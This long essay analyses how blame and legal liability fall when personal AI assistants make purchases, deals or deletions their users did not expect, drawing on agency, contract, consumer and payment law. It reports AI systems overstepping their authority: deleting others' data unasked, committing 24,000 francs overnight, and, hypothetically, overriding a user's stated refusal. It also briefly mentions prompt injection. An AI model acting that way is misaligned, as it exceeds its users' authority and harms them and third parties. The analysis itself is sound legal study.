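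In the case closest to a personal AI, a restaurant owner and the owner of an electronics shop share a website server. The shop owner manages the server but has neither labelled nor backed up the data. The restaurant owner gives an AI the password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website. The AI finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the data belonged to the shop, which loses $100,000.

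The AI received some of the fault in 37% of the first-round allocations for this case. One participant gave it 65% and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company had no direct part in the deletion. Another gave it 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Across all four cases, participants gave the AI some fault in 97 first-round allocations. If they had treated that fault as the deployer's, they would have moved all of it to the deployer in the second round, when they could no longer blame the AI. In 71 of the 97 allocations, at least part of it went to the user or the victim instead. Some of these participants may have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, as courts often do when one party cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this in the 95 allocations where the calculation was possible, and found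 that in 26 of them the user or victim still received more than a proportional share. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, so the deployer's share fell.

The higher figure, 71 of 97, counts any shift of blame away from the deployer as a leak, which makes sense only if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does. The 26 cases are better evidence that some people shift the AI's blame to the user or victim. In Davos, the user was also the person who lost money, so both kinds of shift would have put more blame on him.

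In a final round, most participants learned a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change who paid. For example, some learned that a victim with at least 50% of the fault would receive nothing. Their allocations crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. In one of the ten, a participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving almost the same explanation as before. The participants all had university degrees and decided alone, so a real jury might behave differently after discussing the case.

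### An experiment on levels of extrapolation

None of these experiments varied how far an AI extrapolated from its user's stated wishes. Köbis and colleagues varied how explicitly people gave instructions, but measured cheating, not blame. Earp and colleagues varied whether a model was trained on the user's writing, but Robin decided to publish in every version. Carro and Lagnado came closest, but their results cover the scale only up to level 2, because the AI in their third story pursued its own goal instead of inferring what Brown wanted.

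A better experiment would keep the harm the same and change only the AI's reason for acting. The assistant would buy the same unaffordable sponsorship each time. At level 1 it would act on the founder's order, at level 2 to get a speaking slot, at level 3 because of past purchases, and at level 4 against the founder's stated refusal. In every version, the founder would mean well and the designer would have taken the same precautions.

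Participants would rate how much blame the user, developer, deployer and AI each deserved, and say which of the people and companies should explain the act and which should pay. They would also estimate what each party could have foreseen and controlled. If the user's blame fell from level to level along with those estimates, that would suggest people care about foresight and control. If it fell between levels 1 and 2 and then stayed the same, people might care only about whether the user chose the purchase.

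Half the participants at each level should read that the deployer had clearly warned the founder about such purchases. This would test whether a warning raises the user's blame and whether it lowers the deployer's. Another set of stories should replace the AI with a human assistant, to separate people's reactions to AI from their reactions to anyone who goes beyond instructions. If the ratings varied about as much as those of Brown in Carro and Lagnado's study, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two levels would require about 170 people per level. Testing whether the warning's effect differs between levels would require several times as many.

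The die-roll task could similarly test the people who delegate. Participants would first report some rolls themselves. A program would then offer to report the rest, based either on a prediction of what they would have reported or on an estimate of what they would approve of on reflection. Some honest participants might accept a prediction they expected to be too generous, since they would gain from false reports without even setting a dial. A program that modelled their ideals might instead make them more honest, as long as they could not switch it off when it cost them money.

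## Agency law on acts beyond an agent's authority

An assistant may agree to a deal that the person they act for never wanted. The law of agency determines whether that person has to honour the deal and, if not, who compensates the other side. The standard American account is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow although no legislature has enacted it. Its rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation that someone can sue.

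### Principal, agent and third party

Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person (the principal) shows assent that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Most disputes also involve a third party, because principals use agents to deal with other people. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, describes the agent as the principal's "interface" with others. If agency law applied to software, Heyneman would have been the principal in Davos, the AI the agent, and the Swiss businessman the third party.

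An agent's duties to the principal are separate from the agent's power to bind the principal to a third party. *Authority of Agents*, an entry in Max-EuP 2012, an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that European rules keep the two apart, while the English concept of agency covers both. Suppose a founder privately tells a human assistant never to spend more than 1,000 francs, but introduces her to the organisers as the person who handles all the founder's bookings. If she signs a booking for 5,000 francs, she has disobeyed the founder, but the founder probably still has to pay.

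### How far actual authority reaches

Under section 2.01, an agent has *actual authority* if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has shown them that the principal wants them to do so. An assistant who correctly guesses that the founder would love a painting does not have actual authority to buy it on that basis alone.

No principal spells out everything, so section 2.02 extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), part of a free legal textbook, gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country and may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf. In another example, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign the purchase contract, but the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has added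 a clause that would send Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration, and Adam has no authority to accept that clause. In a similar case in 2018, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. A personal AI that ticks "I agree" on its user's behalf could accept arbitration clauses without authority several times a day.

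At level 1, the founder expressly authorises the AI to write to the named contact. At level 2, the AI has implied authority to send the letters to other people connected to the programme. That implied authority doesn't cover methods that would serve the founder's goal but that no reasonable assistant would think the founder had approved.

Level 3 is harder. Section 2.02 requires the agent to interpret the principal's words in light of the circumstances the agent knows about, which here include the founder's old receipts. If the founder asks for a slot and has paid 500 francs for similar slots three times, an assistant could reasonably take the request to cover a fourth such fee. But the receipts only help to interpret a request, and there is no request if the AI buys a slot unasked because the founder usually likes them. The founder's payment to an organiser last year was not an instruction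 to the AI to pay one this year. It would be different if the AI had bought the earlier slots itself and the founder had accepted each of them without complaint.

The same context can take authority away. An assistant who had read the founder's bank statements could not reasonably believe that the founder wanted to spend 24,000 francs they did not have. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Suppose the founder asks the AI in January to book a slot, and in March writes to a friend that they have sold the company and are finished with conferences. An AI that has read the letter should not book the slot, but the letter doesn't authorise it to book a holiday instead. Under agency law, a model of the user's wishes is therefore a stronger basis for stopping an act than for justifying one.

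By level 4, the AI normally no longer has actual authority. The founder asked for the trip, and under section 2.02 an agent can't reasonably interpret an instruction in a way they know the principal did not mean. Section 8.09 also requires the agent to follow lawful instructions. A human assistant who thinks the trip unwise can argue against it or resign, but not cancel it, because agency is subject to the principal's control. The same objection applies if a designer appeals to the duty of loyalty in section 8.01 on the grounds that the AI declined the trip for the founder's benefit.

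There may be a small exception for known preferences that don't affect the principal's economic interests. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led the drafting of the Restatement, has discussed whether an agent may disregard such a preference if the agent thinks following it would be misguided. Even if the agent may, the exception would hardly cover a founder's choice between career and home.

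A founder can also authorise level-4 acts in advance. If they tell the AI to turn down any trip it thinks they would regret, refusing such a trip is within its authority, because the founder has shown they want it to use its own judgement. Just switching on a setting called "smart scheduling" would not show that.

### The Davos sponsorship under each doctrine

A sponsorship could have served Heyneman's goal, since the organisers of expensive events often sell access to them. But the sum was large for a small company, and the published accounts do not mention a budget or suggest that the offer would have expired before he woke up. A careful human assistant would have waited, so the AI would probably have lacked actual authority, though the exact wording of his request could change that. Yao's classification of the sponsorship as a means the agent selected does not settle whether the AI had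 authority, because an agent can select a means that the user never authorised.

*Apparent authority* depends on the third party's belief instead of the agent's. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that this belief must be reasonable and must trace to something the principal did. The AI's own assurance that it could spend the money is therefore not enough. The businessman would have to point to an act of Heyneman's, such as letting the AI write from an email account in his name. That might reasonably suggest that the AI could arrange meetings, but it is weaker evidence that the AI could commit Heyneman to 24,000 francs, especially if the businessman knew he was dealing with software.

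If the businessman thought that Heyneman was writing the messages himself, apparent authority is a poor fit, because the businessman had no belief about an agent. He might instead rely on estoppel under section 2.05. A person who carelessly leads someone to believe that a transaction is on that person's account can be liable if the someone justifiably acts on the belief and is worse off as a result. An organiser who had turned away another sponsor could make this argument, but one who had only sent an invoice probably could not.

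Even if the agent had no authority, the user may accept the deal afterwards. Under section 4.01, *ratification* gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it. The principal can ratify in words or through conduct that reasonably implies consent. They must accept the whole deal or none of it, and ratification generally does not bind a principal who was unaware of important facts. Heyneman paid nearly 4,000 euros, which does not look like acceptance of a deal for 24,000 francs. He seems to have bought something smaller instead. If he had taken a sponsor's benefits knowing the price, he could hardly have refused to pay.

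Users of personal AIs could easily ratify a deal without meaning to, because they often learn about it only when the benefits arrive. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. Even if the quotes did not bind him at first, honouring them would probably have ratified them. German law gives the user more protection. Under section 177 of the German Civil Code, reproduced in LawEuro's *Agency and authority*, the other party can demand to know whether the principal accepts the contract, and two weeks of silence after that counts as a refusal.

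Ratification can also apply to the declined trip. If the founder wakes up, is glad about the withdrawal and tells the organisers so, the law can treat it as authorised from the start.

### No agent to sue

If a human assistant had bought the sponsorship, the assistant might have had to bear the loss instead of Heyneman or the organisers. Section 8.09 requires an agent to stay within their actual authority. When an agent breaks that duty and apparent authority binds the principal anyway, the principal can claim the loss from the agent. A principal who ratifies the deal only to avoid a greater loss can still make that claim.

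When the deal does not bind the principal, the third party can sue the agent instead. Under section 6.10, someone who makes a contract for another person without the power to do so gives the third party an implied warranty of authority. Even if they honestly believed they had authority, they owe damages, which include the benefit the third party expected from the deal. The agent owes nothing if the principal ratifies the contract, if the agent gave notice that they made no such warranty, or if the third party knew the agent lacked actual authority.

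Suppose the organisers would have spent 9,000 francs on tickets, dinners and banners for their new sponsor and been 15,000 francs better off after those expenses. A human assistant who acted without authority could owe them the 15,000 francs. Section 179 of the German code limits this liability for agents who did not know that they lacked authority. Such an agent owes only what the third party lost by relying on that authority, which might be 2,000 francs for banners already printed, and owes nothing if the third party should have known that the agent lacked authority.

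| Basis for the deal | If a human agent made it | If an AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The user pays | The user pays |
| Apparent authority only | The user pays but can claim the loss from the agent | The user pays and has no agent to sue |
| Ratification | The user pays | The user pays |
| None of these | The third party can sue the agent | The third party has no agent to sue |

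An AI has no money and cannot be sued, so the loss stays with whoever first bears it under the rules on authority. If Heyneman had let the AI write from his own email address, that might decide whether he or the organisers bore the whole loss. Either might still have a claim against the designer under contract or tort law, but the rules on authority provide none unless the designer counts as an agent. A human assistant might not have 15,000 francs either, but knows that they may have to pay and so has a good reason to check before signing.

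### Acting on presumed wishes

Some legal rules come closer than actual authority to letting an agent act on what someone would have wanted. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, allows someone who has agreed to handle another person's affairs to depart from that person's instructions if they can assume that the person would approve on learning the facts. They must first give notice and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. The rule was made for unpaid helpers, and section 675 extends it to paid services.

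Section 665 concerns what the actual person would approve, given their own values and some extra facts. If the founder accepted a trip because they had forgotten their child's birthday, the AI could probably assume that they would want to cancel. It could not assume this merely because it thought they should care more about their family. Section 665 therefore allows for better information, but not for the further reflection assumed in a modelled ideal. Even in the birthday case, the AI would have to tell the founder and wait.

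Under section 665, an AI that wanted to depart from an instruction would have to ask and wait for an answer, however confident it was, unless delay would be dangerous. The AI in the off-switch calculation, by contrast, stopped asking once it was sure enough. Overconfidence alone would therefore not excuse acting without asking. The founder would not face constant questions, because the rule applies only when the AI wants to go against an instruction, not each time it fills a gap. American law is less demanding. Kolt writes that agents have a duty to seek clarification only in some circumstances, and that asking can burden the principal and reduce the value of delegating.

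Davos is in Switzerland, which has a stricter rule than Germany, although the event's location does not settle which country's law governed Heyneman's deal. Article 397 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (*Federal Act of 30 March 1911*, droit-bilingue.ch) allows an agent to depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent them from getting permission and they can safely assume that the principal would have given it. A sleeping founder will be reachable again soon, and a phone call could probably wake them.

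Sections 677 to 683 of the German code deal with people who act for someone else without instruction or any other right to do so, such as a neighbour who breaks a window to turn off a burst pipe. The neighbour must act as the owner's interests require, taking account of the owner's "real or putative intent", tell the owner as soon as appropriate, and wait for a decision if waiting is safe. The neighbour can reclaim expenses if the intervention matched both the owner's interests and their real or presumed wishes. Someone who intervenes to ward off an imminent danger to the other person is liable only for intentional harm and gross negligence.

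An intervener who misjudges the other person's wishes is in a much worse position. Under section 678, they must compensate that person for any damage if they should have realised that the intervention was unwelcome, even if they carried it out with perfect care. They escape this liability if the mistake was understandable. In either case, they normally can't reclaim their expenses as of right and can demand only whatever the other person gained.

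If an AI bought the speaking course that the founder had turned down, and section 678 applied to the AI's deployer, the deployer would have to compensate the founder for the fee, even if the course was excellent and the price fair. The AI had access to the refusal, so the deployer could hardly claim that the mistake was unavoidable. Section 679 allows an intervener to disregard a person's contrary wishes only to fulfil certain duties in good time, such as a legal duty to maintain someone or a duty whose fulfilment is in the public interest. It makes no exception for what the person would want on reflection.

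These sections might not apply to a deployer that already has a contract with the founder, but they cover the closest legal equivalent to an AI that acts only on its model of someone's wishes. They make the intervener bear much of the risk of misjudging those wishes.

The law lets some people override another person's wishes, such as a guardian acting for someone who can no longer make decisions. But a guardian's power comes from a statute or a court, and a founder who buys an assistant has not asked for anyone to have that power over them. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works on private law, excludes such cases from the rules on agents in its principles for international commercial contracts, which cover only voluntary relationships.

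### Duties that grow with discretion

US brokerage law has long dealt with agents who make repeated decisions without asking. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (1978), an investor accused his stockbroker of "churning", or trading excessively to earn commissions. The U.S. District Court explained how a broker's duties depend on who makes the decisions.

In a non-discretionary account, the customer decides what to buy and sell. The broker must research a stock before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest in it and get authorisation before each trade. These duties end when the trade is complete, and the broker has no duty to watch the market for the customer afterwards.

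In a discretionary account, the broker can trade without asking the customer each time, but has broader duties. They must follow the customer's needs and objectives, as stated in the authorisation papers or "as apparent from the customer's investment and trading history". They must also keep up with the market, report each completed trade and explain the risks of their general approach. If they trade more riskily than the average customer would prefer, they must explain the possible consequences.

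Inferring what a customer wants from their history is close to level 3, so American law already accepts some extrapolation of this kind. But the customer must first give the broker discretion, and the broker then owes more explanation than one who only carries out orders. The court's reference to the customer's "needs" leaves little room, if any, for level 4, because the broker has to find those needs in the customer's papers and past trades, not in a theory of what the customer ought to want.

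The U.S. District Court also described a hybrid account, in which the customer formally makes the decisions but the broker has taken control. In an earlier case, *Hecht v. Harris*, a 77-year-old widow received a confirmation slip for each trade and a monthly statement, and spoke to her broker several times a week. The court still found that he controlled the account and held him liable for churning. A deployer that sends its users many notifications, or asks for approvals they barely read, could be in a similar position, because users may have plenty of information about individual acts without understanding the overall pattern.

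A later case, *Kwiatkowski*, limits this comparison. According to a note on the case by the law firm Paul Weiss (2002), a broker owes the additional duties on a non-discretionary account only when a client's incapacity or vulnerability means that the broker has effectively taken control. A competent founder who taps "accept" without reading would probably not qualify. Still, brokerage law provides a workable principle for personal AIs. A deployer's duties could depend on how much its product decides in practice, and not only on what its settings allow the user to decide.

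### Whether agency law fits an AI

An AI does not meet the legal definition of an agent. Section 1.01 requires an agent to consent to the relationship, which an AI cannot do. Kolt summarises section 1.04 as requiring a principal or agent to be an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can have rights and obligations. Kleinberger states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

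The rules on authority also pose a problem because they depend on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt describes the question of what an AI believes as difficult and controversial. A court could avoid that question by asking what a reasonable person with the AI's instructions and information would have believed. This test would be demanding for an assistant with years of its user's messages, because a reasonable person who had read them all would know a great deal about what the user did not want.

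If the AI is not an agent, the law could treat it as a tool. In 2006, DeMott compared software agents to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. On that view, the AI's message is the user's own message, and some statutes on automated contracts take a similar approach. Unlike a fax machine, however, the AI chooses the sponsor and agrees the price. Kolt argues that it is no longer accurate to describe software agents as merely following their programming.

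Kolt draws lessons from agency law whether or not an AI is a legal agent. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not say which platforms, products or sales methods are acceptable, so the AI has to interpret the instruction much as a human agent would. Agency law has rules for agents who know more than their principals, must use discretion, face conflicts of interest or delegate work. Kolt suggests adapting these rules, for example by building AIs that are uncertain about their users' goals and therefore ask more often. Another possibility is to presume that an AI has been disloyal unless it can explain how its act served the user.

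He is less optimistic about the usual ways of controlling agents. A bonus or the threat of a penalty can influence a person, but money does not necessarily influence how software behaves. Users may also struggle to monitor an AI whose decisions are fast, numerous and hard to interpret. He therefore argues that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI. They would use it to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering solutions. Some of these solutions rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. A bank's API, for instance, could reject any payment above a set limit. Desai and Riedl say such controls are arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. That's plausible for payments, since a human agent can sign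 first and face the consequences later, while a program can't make a payment that the bank's software refuses. But the Davos agent reached its agreement by writing to people. A limit on payments would not have stopped it from promising 24,000 francs, because an email system would still deliver the promise.

They also find that computer science has largely ignored the duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and propose that developers include both when training AI systems to follow human values. Better training, technical limits and clearer explanations would probably make unauthorised deals rarer, but somebody would still have to pay for those that remained.

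The duty of loyalty is awkward to apply to an AI. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The larger concern is that companies build them for profit, and an AI might use a user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Section 8.05 forbids a human agent from using confidential information this way. Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to it, but only after the agent discloses the important facts, and only for a particular act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. Consent through a sentence in long terms of service might not meet that standard.

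Control creates a similar difficulty. An agent acts subject to the principal's control, but the deployer can change the model, its memory or its rules for when to ask first without consulting the founder. The founder can give instructions and close the account, but cannot decide how the AI will interpret them. This is a reason to look for the agent at the deployer rather than describe the AI as the founder's agent.

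### Putting the deployer in the agent's place

Someone who books a holiday through a travel agency deals with the agency, whichever clerk or computer makes the booking. The deployer of a personal AI could likewise be the user's agent. Unlike its AI, the deployer can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages. It would have to keep the AI within the authority the user gave, compensate the user if it failed, and give third parties the same implied warranty of authority that a human agent gives.

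The deployer fits this role better than the developer because it has the relationship with the user and usually sets the AI's spending limits and approval steps. If a fault in the underlying model caused the loss, the deployer could seek compensation from the developer. Similarly, under section 3.15, an agent who appoints a subagent to help with the work is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. With a similar rule for AI, the founder would not have to find out whose model made the mistake.

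Many deployers would object that they only supply software and never agreed to act for anyone. American courts look at the facts of a relationship and not just the label in the contract, but they need evidence that the deployer consented to act on the user's behalf. A product that only sends letters its user has dictated provides little such evidence. The evidence is stronger when the deployer advertises an assistant that manages its user's affairs and decides what to buy, and stronger still when the assistant's model of the user's ideals overrides what the user asked for. For most products, legislation would probably be necessary to put the deployer fully in an agent's legal position.

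Users might also take advantage of the arrangement. A founder who regretted an authorised sponsorship could claim that the AI had misunderstood, leaving the deployer to pay. A human assistant could give their own account of what the founder told them, but the deployer would need the founder's instructions and settings as evidence. The founder should lose the claim if they clearly authorised the purchase.

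The duty of loyalty would be the hardest to transfer. One deployer may serve thousands of users who want the same few speaking slots, and both sides of a negotiation may use its assistants. Section 8.03 forbids an agent to deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, and section 8.06 allows an agent to act for both sides only with proper disclosure and consent. If the deployer counted as a single agent for all its users, it could break these rules whenever two of its assistants negotiated with each other. A court or legislature could impose a narrower duty that forbids the deployer to favour its own interests or use one user's secrets to help another.

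The cost of the implied warranty might be manageable. If the AI makes an unauthorised deal for one user in a thousand each year, and each deal costs the third party 15,000 francs in lost profit, the deployer would owe 15 francs a year per user. A spending cap, at the 5 francs per user assumed earlier, would be cheaper if it prevented most of the deals. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the deployer's incentive to install a cap, which disappears when nobody is liable for the agent's promises.

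A deployer could also reduce its risk of liability by limiting what its AI appears able to promise. Section 6.10 protects an agent who gives notice that they do not guarantee their authority. The AI could begin every negotiation by telling the other side that it cannot commit its user to more than 500 francs without the user's confirmation. If the businessman in Switzerland had received that message, he could not reasonably have believed that he had sold a sponsorship for 24,000 francs before Heyneman woke up and agreed to it.

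## Who pays for a purchase or contract the user did not expect

Suppose the founder's assistant spends $2,400 overnight on an online public speaking course that the founder had considered for private reasons and decided against. The assistant pays the listed price with the founder's card. The founder has to deal with a seller who may insist on the contract, a bank that may refuse to return the money, and a deployer that may point to its terms of service. Resolving the dispute with one of them does not resolve it with the others. If the bank reverses the charge, for example, the founder may still owe the seller $2,400.

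Agency law's rules on authority could decide the dispute with the seller, but they were made for human agents. Lawmakers have written other rules for contracts made by computers, and payment law has its own test of what a customer has authorised.

### The user and the seller

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which accepts that computers can make a contract without anyone watching. *Anumati* (2026) interprets section 14 of the Act as binding people to contracts that their electronic agents make, even without their knowledge. The section itself only removes the objection that no human reviewed the deal, so people can still raise other defences, such as mistake. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no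 chance to correct it. This helps a buyer who mistypes an order on an automated website, but not one whose own assistant has misjudged what to buy.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adapt for their own legislation. Under Article 7, an automated system's act is attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The purchase of the course therefore counts as the founder's act.

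UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the Model Law separates attribution from liability. Article 7 identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines the consequences. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited to decide who "used" it. The founder would probably count as the user at every level, because the founder receives the course and the rule is not concerned with who runs the system as a service for others. This would probably hold even at level 4, where the founder could argue that the deployer had most of the control because the deployer designed the model of the founder's ideals.

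Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an act by the AI if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article is optional, so a country can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. One view during the drafting was that an act is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or made it only on fundamentally different terms, had they known of the act beforehand.

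Someone in the position of the Swiss businessman in the Davos case might be unable to rely on the deal under Article 8. If he knew he was negotiating with software acting for a small startup, he arguably should have checked that a person there expected to pay 24,000 francs. The seller of the course is in a much stronger position, because the order was ordinary, at the ordinary price, and the seller could not have known that the founder had already decided against it. Article 8 works best when an act looks strange to the other party. A wrong guess about what a user wants usually looks like a normal sale, so the article gives users little protection against the typical errors of levels 3 and 4.

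At level 4, the founder may not even meet the first condition. If the deployer clearly warned that the assistant might buy things its user had refused, the founder could reasonably have expected such a purchase, so the warning could help the seller. UNCITRAL accepts that information about a system's design can be relevant here, but adds that users may not readily understand it.

Parties can also agree to exclude article 8. A seller's website might say that customers accept everything their assistants do, and the founder's assistant might agree to that term while placing the order. The founder would then have to argue that accepting the term was itself an unexpected act.

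### Whose knowledge counts when both sides use software

If the seller also leaves the sale to a program, no human on either side knows about the deal when it is made. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered such a contract in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. With the market short of orders, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.

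That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program offered ether at 10 bitcoin each when it found too few other orders to work from. This was about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had known or should have known this. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the program and the moment of the contract. It asked whether Boonen, who was also a director of B2C2, knew or should have known that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price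 partly so that the program could keep running in an empty market, and the majority accepted that he had not set out to exploit anyone's error. It also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades, and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

Jonathan Mance dissented, objecting that the majority ignored the circumstances of the actual trades merely because computers had made them. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have attributed the trades to anything but a fundamental error. When Boonen found the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

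The majority's approach is hard to apply to a personal AI. Boonen worked for the firm that made the trades, and his program always responded to the same situation in the same way. The people who trained the founder's assistant work for another company, have probably never heard of the course, and could not list everything the assistant might buy. A court would learn little about the founder's purchase from their past intentions.

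Mance's approach works better for obvious errors. Suppose a hotel's pricing program offers a $240 room for $24,000 by mistake, and the founder's assistant accepts. The founder could lose under the majority's test if the hotel's programmer never thought about such an error. But any hotelier who looked at the booking would see the mistake. Article 8 would probably protect the founder too, because it covers what the other party should have known. Neither approach would undo the purchase of the course unless the court treated the founder's private decision as one of the circumstances the seller had to consider. Sellers would then bear the risk of facts they could not discover.

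### Stronger protection for consumers

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025) go further for people who buy as private individuals. They are proposals for legislation and are not yet binding. The Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Under article 6, the supplier of an assistant must build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or else let consumers opt out entirely. The confirmation model requires the consumer's approval before the assistant makes a contract, while the objection model lets the assistant go ahead unless the consumer stops it.

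The choice between these models matters most while the user is asleep. An assistant that waits for confirmation may miss a cheap ticket, but it won't buy the course. If the assistant instead announces the purchase at two in the morning and allows an hour to object, the founder has almost no control. An assistant that goes ahead unless the user objects therefore needs to set a deadline that allows for when the user is likely to read the message.

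Article 22 limits attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The Institute's summary mentions no requirement that the seller knew or should have known of the departure. If there is none, the founder could escape the contract for the course even though the seller had no reason to be suspicious. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders. She also thought some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission made a similar criticism. Tang's concern about traders is serious, because the seller of the course did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the purchase, whereas the supplier could have made its assistant ask the founder first.

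Businesses can settle these matters by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an act outside the limits set in the parties' contract, an act the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an act that departs from the settings or objectives the user gave the system. The document is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted.

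The choice of definition could decide who pays for an unwanted sponsorship. Suppose the founder's company and the organisers agree in advance that their assistants may make bookings of up to 5,000 francs, and the founder tells the assistant to get a speaking slot but sets no price limit. A 24,000-franc sponsorship is unexpected by the contract's limits, and the parties could argue about whether it was reasonable to expect it. But it arguably serves the objective the founder gave the assistant, so under the last definition the founder might have to pay.

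Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also offer several options for what happens to an unexpected deal. The user might be released automatically, or only if they object and the other side agrees. The user might instead have to give prompt notice or remain bound, or be free to accept or reject the deal. That last option could let a company keep the unexpected deals its assistant made that turned out well and reject the rest, so the other party would need a short deadline for the company's choice.

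European consumers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, whether or not they expected the purchase. The founder might therefore avoid a dispute about levels of extrapolation. But consumers lose this right for digital content once they have agreed to immediate access and acknowledged that they will lose it. An assistant that ticks the box for immediate access to the course may therefore have given up the founder's easiest way to cancel the purchase.

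EU law also requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the seller provides no such step, the order does not bind the consumer. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, notes that it is unclear whether an AI can make this acknowledgement for a person. Some assistants order through an API, so there is no button to press. Busch, who helped to draft the European Law Institute's consumer rules, finds little guidance in EU consumer law on how the consumer, the supplier of the AI and the seller should share the loss from an unexpected purchase. Busch suggests requiring a new human confirmation above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. A price threshold would trigger a confirmation more reliably for the sponsorship than for the course.

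### The user and the bank

In the United States, the founder's rights against the bank depend partly on whether the assistant used a debit card or a credit card. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. Under the text in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

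The purchase of the course may not qualify, even though an assistant at level 4 normally has no actual authority, because the regulation makes an exception for anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines this as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to make transfers. The official commentary applies the exception to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond the consumer's instructions. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

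The regulation was not written with AI in mind, and an AI is not a "person" who can receive a card. On either of the two obvious readings, the payment counts as authorised, even though the assistant bought something the founder had refused. If the assistant is only a tool, the founder initiated the payment. If the deployer is the person making the payment, the founder gave it the card details. Turning off purchases in the assistant's settings would not be enough to make later payments unauthorised if the deployer still had the card details, because the notice has to reach the bank.

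The founder has a better case if they never gave the assistant any card details and it found them, for example, in an old email. The founder gave it access to the mailbox, but it is doubtful that this amounts to handing over the card. A payment caused by prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in material the AI reads, is also different because the founder did not choose to give that stranger access. The bank could reply that the payment came from an assistant the founder had equipped to pay. It might also say that the founder benefited if they received what the attacker ordered.

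Whether a transfer counts as authorised matters because a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised one usually loses little or nothing. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank cannot make a consumer bear any of the loss from an unauthorised transfer unless it has already given them three disclosures, including a summary of their liability and the contact details for reporting a problem. These protections do not apply to authorised transfers. Regulation E also covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover a startup's business account.

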